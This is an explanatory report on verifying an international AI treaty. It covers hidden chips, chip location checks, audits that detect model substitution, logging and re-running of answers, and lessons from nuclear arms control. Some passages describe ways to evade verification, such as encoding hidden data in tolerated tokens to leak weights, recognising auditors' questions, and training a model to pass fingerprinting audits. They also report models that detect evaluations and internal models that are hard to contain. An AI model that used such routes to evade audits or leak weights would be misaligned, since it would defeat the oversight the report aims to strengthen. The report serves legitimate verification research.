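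How soon undeclared chips become a problem depends on where a treaty sets its limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which ban training above a fixed amount of compute, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Performing 10^27 FLOP in 90 days would take about 320,000 H100s, and satellites would have a good chance of seeing the 320 MW site. For 10^24 FLOP, 320 chips and a third of a megawatt would be enough.

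The limit would probably have to fall over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year, so work that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 took about 1,000 in 2024. At that rate, a limit of 10^27 FLOP would have to drop to 10^24 in a little over six years to keep covering the same abilities. They warned in 2024 that automated AI research could speed this up. A treaty that restricts only the most capable models of the day would be less affected, because those models will probably still take the most compute.

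The ranking depends on generous assumptions about the other two tasks. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that every declared chip is in a facility with inspectors and cameras, and they leave out legal, commercial and political obstacles. If an operator can forge chip readings, monitoring of declared sites might fail just as early. But if factory tracking works, the verifier has to find the hidden chips only once, because no new ones can be added.

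Nuclear inspectors once neglected undeclared sites. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the International Atomic Energy Agency's early reliance on routine facility inspections contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. The agency later began to consider everything it knew about a country's nuclear abilities.

### Data centres on the seabed

A state might try to hide its chips from satellites by putting them under water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, September 2026) examines whether a run on 100,000 H100-class chips could happen there. Small underwater data centres already exist. Microsoft kept 864 servers in a sealed steel cylinder off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander operates commercial capsules off Hainan. The hidden run would need 150 to 200 MW, or 75 to 100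 capsules of 2 MW each, and no independently verified capsule has used as much as 2 MW.

Power and cooling would be manageable for a data centre on the seabed, since submarine cables already carry far more electricity than it would need and the sea would remove the heat. Maintenance is the main obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would stop about every half hour. Technicians often fix such faults by unplugging and cleaning optical connections, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule on the seabed. Microsoft's undersea servers failed at only an eighth of the rate of servers on land, but the ones that failed stayed broken until the company raised the cylinder. A state could install many spare chips and connections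 to make up for failures, but this would take a lot of money and time.

Once the capsules were running, they would be hard to detect. Teague and colleagues estimate the warming of the water with:

temperature rise = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of seawater × current speed × width of the site × mixing depth)

A data centre releasing 200 MW of heat into the sea across a site 100 metres wide would warm the water by about 0.3 °C, assuming the heat mixes through 10 metres of water and the current flows at 0.17 metres per second. Satellites would probably miss this, because the sea surface naturally varies by 0.3 to 0.5 °C and most coastal currents are faster, which would reduce the warming. A data centre in a calm lake would be easier to detect, because the water could warm by 0.7 °C, or 2.4 °C in summer.

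Listening would work slightly better. The transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and an underwater microphone might hear them from 5 to 20 kilometres away. But the microphone would usually have to be inside the state's territorial waters, and ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same pitch.

A verifier has the best chance of finding the site while the state is building it. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle power cables this large. Teague and colleagues suggest following these ships by AIS and using radar to find any that switch it off. The search for hidden chips would then depend directly on ship tracking and share its weaknesses. A state that laid its cables before the treaty began, or passed them off as ordinary commercial work, would leave little to notice, although repair visits might still reveal the site.

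Teague and colleagues conclude that a data centre is much easier to hide on land than on the seabed. Operators can make repairs in a mine, and a data centre disguised as an ordinary industrial building can receive chips in ordinary lorries. On their findings, the seabed is a minor worry, but only because operators have these better options.

### Splitting one run across many sites

A large training run can be split across many small sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 sites of 5,000 chips each. Each site would use about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and would be too small for satellites to detect reliably. Exchanging results over long distances slows training, but Google has trained its Gemini models across several data centres, and researchers have found ways to exchange results less often. Scher and Thiergart think a state determined to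 break a treaty could easily afford to pay 30 percent more for a split run.

An operator could also rent the chips from several cloud companies, so that each company sees a job below the size it must report. Researchers call this structured training, after the practice of splitting financial transactions to stay under a reporting limit.

Someone has to add up the pieces to notice this. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of how much capacity cloud companies supply to each customer, and they want chip sellers to search company records for hidden links between buyers. If cloud companies ran the same search on their customers and shared the results, a verifier could see that five apparently separate customers had one owner. The audits depend on the cloud companies' own records, but a customer would need the help of every company it rented from to falsify those records.

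Traffic between sites is another sign. A run split between sites has to exchange results constantly over outside connections, which a run in one building does not. Encryption would hide the content of this traffic but not its volume.

Scher and Thiergart would go further and physically limit the volume of data. A group of 128 chips could have fast connections among themselves but a slow link to the outside, wide enough for text answers and too narrow for training. Suppose the group produces 100,000 words or word fragments a second, at four bytes each, or 0.4 megabytes a second. Training a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would require sending 2 terabytes for each full exchange, which would take about 58 days at that speed. Even if compression shrank the exchange a hundredfold, it would take 14 hours. These figures are invented, but they show why the limit could allow text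 answers and block training. An inspector would have to visit every group to check the cables, so the method works only for chips that the verifier already knows about.

### Timing a chip's reply

A registry shows where a chip should be, and the verifier needs some way to check that it is still there. Asking the chip for GPS coordinates would repeat the weakness of AIS, because the operator could send false ones. A timed reply is harder to fake:

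1. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

The fresh number rules out a recorded reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the time gives a maximum distance:

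maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply that takes 10 milliseconds (ms) must have come from within about 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. The chip is usually much closer, because cables bend and signing takes time. Radio signals travel faster than light does in fibre, so an operator with a chain of radio links could stretch the limit to 1,500 kilometres. Even that would not reach Hainan from a landmark in Singapore, roughly 2,000 kilometres away. Northern Vietnam is harder, because ruling out China for a chip 200 kilometres from the border would require the nearest landmark to get its answer within about 2 ms.

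An operator can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near, but a slow one proves nothing about where it is. Avellar and Grunewald warn that operators could also use private high-speed cables to make a chip seem closer. This works only if the verifier has allowed for the detours of ordinary internet traffic. If the verifier assumes that half of a 10 ms reply time is lost to detours, it will place the chip within 500 kilometres, but an operator with a direct cable could keep the chip twice as far away. A verifier that uses the physical limit avoids this error but has to accept a larger area in which the chip could be.

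Ansari considers the software version feasible in the near term and harder to fool than GPS. Developers have tested a rudimentary prototype on the H100. Two cost estimates differ, though both come from a 2024 report by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne. Ansari puts the total below $1 million over several years, with several dozen landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald give up to $1 million for the software plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Either would be a small expense for a large chipmaker.

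### Stolen keys and silent chips

The method depends on the secret key staying in the chip. Anyone who extracted the key could load it into another computer near the landmark, and that computer would answer on time while the real chip worked in another country. Scher and Thiergart note that the H100 has such a key but doubt that it would withstand an attack by a capable state. They propose putting the chip and a small security processor in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They estimate that this would take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and fit. An operator who took over a landmark server could also falsify the timing without touching the chip.

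The check also works only when a chip is running and connected. It can't track chips on a ship or in a warehouse, where smugglers may divert them, and it gets no reply from a chip that the operator has disconnected from outside networks.

Even so, a registry with regular checks would help, because it would show which chips had stopped responding and when. As with an AIS gap, the cause may be innocent, such as a chip that is broken, in storage, or in a lawful data centre that keeps its machines offline for security.

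Avellar and Grunewald suggest a way to settle such doubts without visiting the site. The US government would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. A chip already in another country would probably arrive late or not at all. Embassy staff would have to check for fakes with copied serial numbers.

A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A customer in China can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and every timed reply will correctly show that the chips are in Malaysia.

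### Smuggling, software and the law

Smugglers have already evaded American controls on chips. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and on 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), he said the diversion happened further down the supply chain, after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer makers. He said the eventual users were hard to identify because they are "not my customers". He maintained that Nvidia had followed the law, and a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company.

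One prosecution illustrates how smugglers could deceive an inspector on site. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the indictment alleges that the scheme replaced the missing servers with non-working replicas that had manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A sticker can carry any number, just as an AIS message can. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test whether the machines work. Requiring a powered-up chip to return a cryptographically signed response would be a stronger check.

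In another case, US officials suspect Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, of routing Nvidia chips to China. Commerce Department investigators began examining the company in 2024, and the case later moved to the Justice Department, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*. Most of the account comes from unnamed officials, and there were no public charges by 1 December 2026.

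Nvidia has developed software that estimates a chip's location from the time it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. The company planned to offer it first on its Blackwell chips, as an option for customers. Huang told the senators that Nvidia had now deployed a system called Fleet Intelligence, which appears to be the same product, but that some customers and countries might not accept it. A buyer who plans to smuggle chips has a reason to decline the software. A rival state in a treaty would also have to trust servers run by an American company.

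Congress may soon require something stronger. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips that go abroad. The mechanism would have to detect diversion "to the maximum extent practicable".

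Location checks by timed signal are only one way to comply. The Commerce Department could accept periodic inspections instead. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also lists statements from the companies themselves as an option, but those would be self-reported data. Rehman, who has no legal training, rightly objects that the word "periodic" doesn't require inspections to be a surprise.

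In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's location-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia has not confirmed this, and Foster said the representatives never put it in writing.

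By early December the bill was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has approved every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose consent it needed, and he gave it on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The package included two other chip bills, one of which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress had not yet published the final text.

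If the March wording is kept, the law would apply to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer abroad. It would probably not apply to chips already installed in other countries unless their owners moved them, and it would not cover chips in the United States at all. It would not help a foreign government find out whether an American company had an undeclared data centre.

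## How could an outsider check which AI model is in use?

A verifier who had found every data centre and accounted for every chip would still not know which model the chips were running. When two tankers swap identities at sea, each position report comes from a real ship but under the wrong name. A company can similarly offer one AI model under another's name. Customers send text to a service and get text back, usually through a connection called an API, and nothing in the reply proves which set of weights produced it.

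A rule on AI models could require a verifier to check any of three claims:

- The model that the company offers to the public is the one that passed the required tests.
- The company is not serving a restricted model to anybody, including a few favoured customers.
- The company's own staff and software use only the models it has declared, in the way it has declared.

Some resellers already appear to substitute models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (*Real Money, Fake Models*, 2026) studied services that sell indirect access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in regions where the makers do not offer them. They put specially written questions to 24 of these offerings and compared the answers with those of known models. Eleven did not match the model they were sold as. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent through Google's own service and about 37 percent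 through the three resellers tested on that set.

They treat such a mismatch as supporting evidence, not proof, and warn that a service that passes today may change its model tomorrow. Most of the resellers they identified were individuals who gave no verifiable identity. A large developer has more to lose than these resellers, so the results show that substitution is easy but not that leading laboratories do it.

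### Comparing answers with a reference copy

An outsider who has a copy of the model's weights can compare its answers with those of the service. This takes statistics, because language models choose their words partly at random and the same question brings different answers each time. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out a procedure that later work builds on:

1. Choose 20 to 25 prompts and send each one to the service about ten times.
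2. Run the reference copy and collect the same number of answers from it.
3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same token (a word or word fragment).
4. Calculate the distance between the two sets of answers:

   distance = average matches between two reference answers + average matches between two service answers − 2 × average matches between one of each

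5. Repeat the calculation many times with reference answers on both sides, to learn how large the distance gets by chance. If the service's distance is larger than nearly all of these, the service is running something different.

As an invented example, suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions out of 50 on average, and so do two answers from the service. If both sides run the same model, a mixed pair, with one answer from each, will also match at about 12 positions, and the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 12) = 0. If mixed pairs match at only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6.

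Gao and colleagues mostly tested the procedure on small changes, such as quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Swaps to a different model were easier to detect. The test caught swaps between close relatives, such as two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, about three times in four, and it caught all the others. The researchers then checked 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, and the output of 11 differed from that of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A failed audit did not prove fraud, since compressed weights or wrong settings would also cause a failure.

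The test has trouble with services that divert only some of their requests to another model, and with honest services that run the same model under different settings. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, proposes a way to tell these cases apart. An unusual setting shifts all of a service's answers, while a substitute model shifts only the answers it wrote. The auditor uses the reference copy to calculate how improbable each answer is, then adjusts the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choices are, to fit the whole batch. The auditor counts the answers that still look improbable and compares that number with what the reference copy produces under 16 to 19 plausible honest configurations.

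*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a test that doesn't require the model's weights. The auditor asks a service for random numbers and strings, which language models produce with biases that differ from model to model. To learn the claimed model's biases, the auditor needs only a trusted service that runs it.

| Test | What it needs for comparison | Honest services wrongly flagged | Substitution caught |
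|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | The model's weights | 5%, by design | 77% (median) when the whole service had changed slightly |
| Mei and colleagues | The model's weights | At most 6.9% on each of 26 services | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, with 10% of 200 requests diverted |
| Zhang, Zhang and Qin | Answers from a trusted service | 1.7% | 85% on average with 30% of requests diverted, for models with clearly different biases |

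Mei and colleagues also gave the 2024 test the same allowance for honest settings, and it never caught a diversion of 10 percent of requests. Their own method failed seriously in one case, when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform with long answers. It caught that substitution at most 7 percent of the time, even with a quarter of the requests diverted. This is worrying because a developer who slightly retrains a model after its safety test also ends up with a model closely related to the one that passed.

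The tests can also be too sensitive. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, and their method flagged 14 of them because of real differences in precision and software. To use any of these tests, a verifier and a company would first have to agree how much a model may change before it counts as a different one.

Another problem is that the makers of the strongest models do not release the weights. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for AI services, statistical audits of such models can only compare a service with its own past answers. If the verifier collected those answers during the official safety test, the comparison could still reveal that a company had submitted one model for testing and served another, and the company would not have to hand over any weights. But the comparison fails if the company can recognise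 the verifier's questions.

### Volkswagen's test software

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. According to the notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency issued to the company in September 2015, the software did this using the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The emission controls worked fully during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The notice covered about 482,000 cars sold in the United States.

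Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them in ordinary traffic. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports that two Volkswagens that met the emissions limit in the laboratory exceeded it on the road, one of them by 15 to 35 times. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unexpected driving conditions. It admitted to the software only when regulators refused to certify its 2016 diesel models.

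An AI company could do the same by sending the verifier's questions to the approved model and everyone else's to another. The verifier's questions may be easy to recognise, since few customers send the same fragment of a Wikipedia article ten times or keep asking for random digits. Mei and colleagues' method is harder to spot because it uses ordinary conversations, coding questions and mathematics problems, and requests only one answer to each. A verifier could make its questions harder still to detect by sending them through the accounts of many ordinary customers, much as the researchers in West Virginia took their cars onto public roads.

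The model itself can also detect the test. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reports more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. Hiding the auditor also does not help against a substitute that imitates the approved model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite work in which researchers trained a weaker model to pass fingerprinting audits.

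Even an auditor the company cannot identify sees only what ordinary customers see. If a company sent one request in a thousand to a restricted model, 200 random requests would probably all miss it. If it offered that model only to a military customer, an outsider's requests would never reach it, however many they sent.

### Committing to a record and re-running a sample

A verifier with the operator's cooperation can check answers one by one. The operator has to commit to a record of each answer before it knows which ones the verifier will examine:

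1. The operator computes a fingerprint of the tested model's weights and settings, in the form of a hash, and registers it with the verifier.
2. For each answer, the operator stores the input, the output, the model's fingerprint and the random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices. It immediately sends the verifier a hash of this record.
3. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random and demands the matching records. The operator can no longer rewrite a record, because the new version would give a different hash.
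4. A machine that both sides trust loads the registered weights, re-runs the input and compares the result with the recorded output.

The verifier learns whether the two outputs agree without needing to see customers' conversations or the weights. Baker and colleagues suggest dividing control of the trusted machine: the verifier would supply and guard the chips, and the operator would control what information leaves the room. They also warn that an operator's code could load stored answers instead of calculating them, so the verifier has to inspect the code.

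Chips with good enough security features could make re-running unnecessary. Scher and Thiergart describe running a model in a protected area of the chip during both testing and public use, so that each side can confirm the code and weights are the same. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has piloted such features with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But the doubts about the security of today's chips apply here too.

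### Why honest re-runs differ

Two honest runs of the same model can give different answers because chips round numbers as they add them. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds it to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits but still round, and the order in which they add depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests they are processing.

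These errors are tiny, but they can change which token ranks highest when two are almost tied, and every later token may then differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model, asked the same question 1,000 times with random choice turned off, gave 80 different answers.

They avoid this problem by having the trusted machine read the recorded answer instead of writing a new one. At each position, the machine works out which token it would have chosen given the text so far and the same random seed. If the record has a different token, the machine measures how far that token's score fell below the score of its own choice. If the machine slightly prefers "red", a recorded "crimson" probably reflects rounding, but a recorded "bicycle" does not. In their tests of honest runs, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly.

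To set the tolerance, the verifier runs the approved model on trusted hardware, using every kind of chip and software that the rules allow, and records how much the results differ. It then chooses a tolerance that only a small share of honest batches, such as 1 percent, would exceed.

With thresholds of this kind, Karvonen and colleagues identified a heavily compressed copy of a model almost perfectly from 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs of text. They needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect subtler changes, because a slightly altered model often chooses the same token as the original more than 95 percent of the time. A completely different model should be easier to detect than either.

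Allowing more kinds of hardware makes the check weaker. When researchers pooled two generations of Nvidia chips for one model, the basic version of their test could no longer detect a small change in the model's temperature setting. One legitimate software package differed from the rest by about as much as a mild form of compression did, and they excluded it from the range of differences the test allows. The parties to a treaty would have to negotiate such choices, and an operator would have a reason to argue for a long list of permitted equipment.

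A dishonest operator can also use the tolerance to smuggle out data. If the check accepts more than one token at some positions, the operator can choose between them to encode a hidden message. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate that this could leak about 0.1 bits per token. A data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is busy and the operator controls every answer. Software that makes results exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek published such software in 2026.

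### How many answers to re-run

As with a registry of chips, the verifier needs to check only a small random sample, however long the log is. If 1 percent of the answers are false and the verifier re-runs 500, the chance of picking at least one false answer is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3 percent.

| Share of logged answers that are false | 100 checked | 500 checked | 3,200 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99.3% | Almost 100% |
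| 0.1% | 10% | 39% | 96% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 5% | 27% |

These figures assume that the re-run detects every false answer in the sample. If it detected only 80 percent of them, the 99.3 percent chance of detection would fall only to about 98 percent. False alarms are more of a problem. If the tolerance wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest answers, a sample of 500 would contain about five false alarms as well as about five answers that were actually false. The verifier would need a stricter threshold for flagging single answers, which is probably practical for detecting a swapped model but not a slightly compressed one.

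### Answers left out of the log

Checking a sample of logged answers provides no evidence about answers the operator never logged. Suppose a company answers a million requests, 900,000 of them with the approved model and 100,000 with a restricted one, and logs only the 900,000. Every record is accurate, so an outsider who re-ran 500 of the logged requests, or all of them, would find nothing wrong.

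An operator can also give the customer one answer and log another. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which proposes mathematical proofs that a model produced a given output, acknowledges that a proof of a repeated calculation is not evidence that the original run took place. An outsider has to compare the log with something the operator did not write.

For a public service, an outsider can collect some customers' own copies of their answers and ask the operator for the matching records. If a tenth of all answers are missing from the operator's log, checking one answer from each of 50 customers gives a 99.5 percent chance of finding at least one that is missing. This assumes that the missing answers are spread evenly among customers. The check would miss a few customers who knowingly use a restricted model, because they would not volunteer their copies.

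*FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to let customers check the model themselves. Each answer would come with a proof that the registered model produced it, and anyone could verify the proof on an ordinary computer without learning the model's weights. Earlier proofs of this kind were far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of about 18 days to prove a single 2,000-token answer from a small model.

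Another option is to use the cable-mounted hashing devices that Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose, which would record a hash of every answer whether or not the operator wanted one. Compute accounting can also reveal unlogged work, because that work still occupies chips, but it would miss amounts smaller than its margin of error.

### Models that stay inside the company

Internal use is the hardest to check from outside. The November 2026 Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

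Internal systems lack almost everything that helps a verifier check a public service. An outsider has no account, so it cannot sample the answers, and no customers hold copies. The verifier has no reference answers for a model that the company never submitted for testing. An unfamiliar model on the company's machines is also not suspicious in itself, because developers always have experimental versions running.

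Hashing the traffic at the edge of the data centre would record what staff send in from their offices. It would miss software agents that run inside the building, for instance to carry out AI research, and send out almost nothing. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues accept that their device can't rule out hidden internal work whose results leave through a very narrow channel. They calculate that an operator could signal about 1,000 bits a day by choosing when to fake hardware failures. That is far too little to transmit a model but enough for a sentence reporting the result of an experiment. Detecting the work itself would require additional devices on the cables between the chips.

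Scher and Thiergart point out that monitoring a model's use requires knowing about every copy of it. They think a promising approach is to use strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and to monitor that building closely. This works for a model the company has declared, but for an undeclared one the verifier would depend mostly on people.

Employees who use an internal model every day know things that instruments outside the company cannot measure. Baker and colleagues propose letting them see some of their employer's declarations in confidence, so they can tell whether the declarations are true. Verifiers would also meet employees regularly in person, which would make it harder for a company or a government to silence the employees. To protect trade secrets, verifiers would keep their questions within an agreed scope. A company could respond by restricting an undeclared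 model to a small, loyal team, but then fewer people could use it.

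## How can a treaty rest on data that the inspected party could alter?

Governments that signed an AI treaty would have to accept limits while relying on records that their rivals could falsify. The United States and the Soviet Union had this problem with nuclear missiles, and international inspectors still have it at nuclear plants. In both cases, the inspected party has supplied much of the data. Negotiators made this tolerable by giving the inspecting side its own record of some of the same facts, and by making it a violation to obstruct the collection of that record.

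### Promises not to hide

For most of the Cold War, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would let the other's inspectors near its missiles. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests partly because the two countries could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Satellites made it possible for each country to monitor the other without sending inspectors. Treaties call satellites, radars and listening stations "national technical means" because each state runs its own from outside the other's territory.

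In Article XII of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 (text from the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library), each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification and not to use deliberate concealment that impeded them. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) notes that the 1972 agreements did not specify which activities would count as impeding.

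The SALT II treaty of 1979 went further and barred shelters over missile silos if they impeded verification, according to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists. It did not require any change in existing construction practices. The negotiators also based some limits on what a satellite could see. If the treaty treated two versions of a bomber differently, the versions had to differ in some way visible from outside.

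### The quarrel over encrypted missile tests

Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't measure how much weight a missile can carry. The United States learned how much missiles could carry partly by intercepting telemetry, the data that a missile sends by radio to its engineers during a test flight. Telemetry shows how long the fuel burned, how the missile accelerated and how often it manoeuvred to release a warhead.

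The Soviet Union began to encrypt some of its missile telemetry. *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, a press report in the CIA Reading Room, describes a test of the SS-18, the heaviest Soviet missile, with encrypted telemetry in December 1978, while Secretary of State Cyrus Vance was in talks on SALT II. Vance wrote in *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* that he understood the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, would accept a ban on withholding telemetry when this impeded verification.

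The final treaty adopted that principle, allowing each side to encrypt its telemetry unless doing so impeded verification. But the text did not list the data that verification required, so the country testing the missile decided what the other side needed to know.

President Reagan reported to Congress in January 1984 that the Soviet Union was deliberately using encryption to impede verification (Reagan Library, 1984). The finding was legally weak because the United States had signed SALT II but never ratified it. The administration therefore classed the encryption as a breach of a legal obligation before 1981 and of a political commitment afterwards. According to a press report in the CIA Reading Room, a Soviet official asked about a later missile, the SS-25, denied concealing anything and said neither side had strict obligations under an unratified treaty.

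The same official asked the Americans which measurements they were missing. An honest answer would have revealed what American receivers could and could not pick up. A verifier of AI rules who complained about a missing reading would similarly reveal the limits of its own monitoring.

The START treaty of 1991 settled the dispute by removing the tester's discretion. According to the Congressional Research Service, each side had to broadcast all measurements made on board during a test flight, with limited exceptions. START banned encryption, jamming, narrow radio beams and capsules that carried the data down for private recovery. Under the US State Department's *Protocol on Telemetric Information*, the tester also had to hand over tapes of the broadcast within 65 days.

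Either side could have altered its tapes of missile-test data, but the other side might have recorded the same broadcast. Falsifying the measurements on board the missile would have been harder, because the tester's own engineers needed accurate data and the other side's radar could track the flight. This worked only because missile tests broadcast their data where a rival can receive it, which AI training runs don't do.

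New START, signed in 2010, needed much less telemetry. It did not limit how much weight a missile could carry, so Defense Secretary Robert Gates said the United States could verify it without the data. The two sides still agreed to exchange telemetry from at most five launches a year, as a gesture of openness. According to the annex published by the US Department of Defense, the tester could not encrypt data from a launch it offered for exchange, but could hide the data from any other launch. How much the verifier has to see therefore depends on the rule. Verifying a limit on the size of training runs would take less intrusive data than verifying a rule about what a model may be used for.

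### Counting missiles at the factory gate

The 1991 treaty also stationed American inspectors outside the factory at Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union assembled mobile missiles, to count the missiles as they came out. Satellites could not do this reliably, because they could not watch all the time or always tell a lorry carrying a missile from another lorry. The proposal to record AI chips as they leave the factory follows the same reasoning.

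Inspectors could also read each mobile missile's serial number and compare it with a shared list. New START extended this numbering to all the missiles and heavy bombers it covered but ended the monitoring at the factory. Critics objected that Russia supplied the list, so the United States could not be sure that each number belonged to only one missile. A registry of AI chips would have the same weakness if only the chips' owners filled it in.

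The Congressional Research Service stresses that inspections under START confirmed what the parties had declared or what satellites had already detected, and were not meant as an independent source of information. In New START's first 11 months, the United States carried out 16 inspections in Russia, and Russia carried out 17 in the United States. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

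Neither side expected to catch every violation. American officials in the 1970s called a treaty adequately verifiable if they could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond to it. For AI, the time to respond might be only the few months of a hidden training run, plus the time the developer took to put the model to use.

### Seals, cameras and the inspectors' own samples

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. It begins with the operator's accounts, which inspectors test with a simple sum:

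material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

At an honest plant, the amount of plutonium unaccounted for is close to zero, but measurement errors keep it from being exactly zero. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs. Counting compute at a large data centre has the same problem, because a few percent of unexplained use could hide a training run.

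Inspectors therefore add controls that don't depend on the accounts. They fix seals to containers and doors. One common type is a small metal cap with unique scratches inside. The agency photographs the scratches before use and checks them against the photographs after an inspector brings the seal back. A seal shows that someone opened a container, though it can't stop them. Cameras in tamper-evident housings cover the time between visits.

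Inspectors also take their own samples, send them to the agency's laboratories and compare the results with the operator's figures. Unattended instruments can sign their readings with a secret key, and they sit in sealed cases so that the operator can't reach the sensor or the key. With a signature alone, the operator could still feed a false signal into the sensor, a gap that remains in authenticated ship broadcasts. When inspectors have to use the operator's own instrument, they can test it with reference material of known composition.

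Inspectors also visit nuclear plants during construction, to check that the building matches its plans and has no hidden rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest the same for data centres, where a hidden room could hold undeclared chips.

### Ninety grams in North Korea

These methods faced a severe test in 1992, soon after North Korea accepted inspections. In May it declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated in a single operation from damaged reactor fuel. Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and had the dust analysed.

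Plutonium dust records its own age. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241, and half of it does so in about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then starts to build up again from zero. After *t* years:

americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = 2^(*t* ÷ 14.3) − 1

The ratio is about 0.05 after one year, 0.10 after two and 0.16 after three. Dust from a single operation would all have given the same date. The agency concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium on at least three occasions, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium in the waste North Korea presented also did not match the plutonium it had declared.

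The samples showed that the declaration was false, but not by how much. The agency could have worked that out from the missing waste. American satellite images showed two places near the plant that looked like waste stores, and the agency asked to visit them. North Korea replied that they were military sites with no connection to its nuclear programme.

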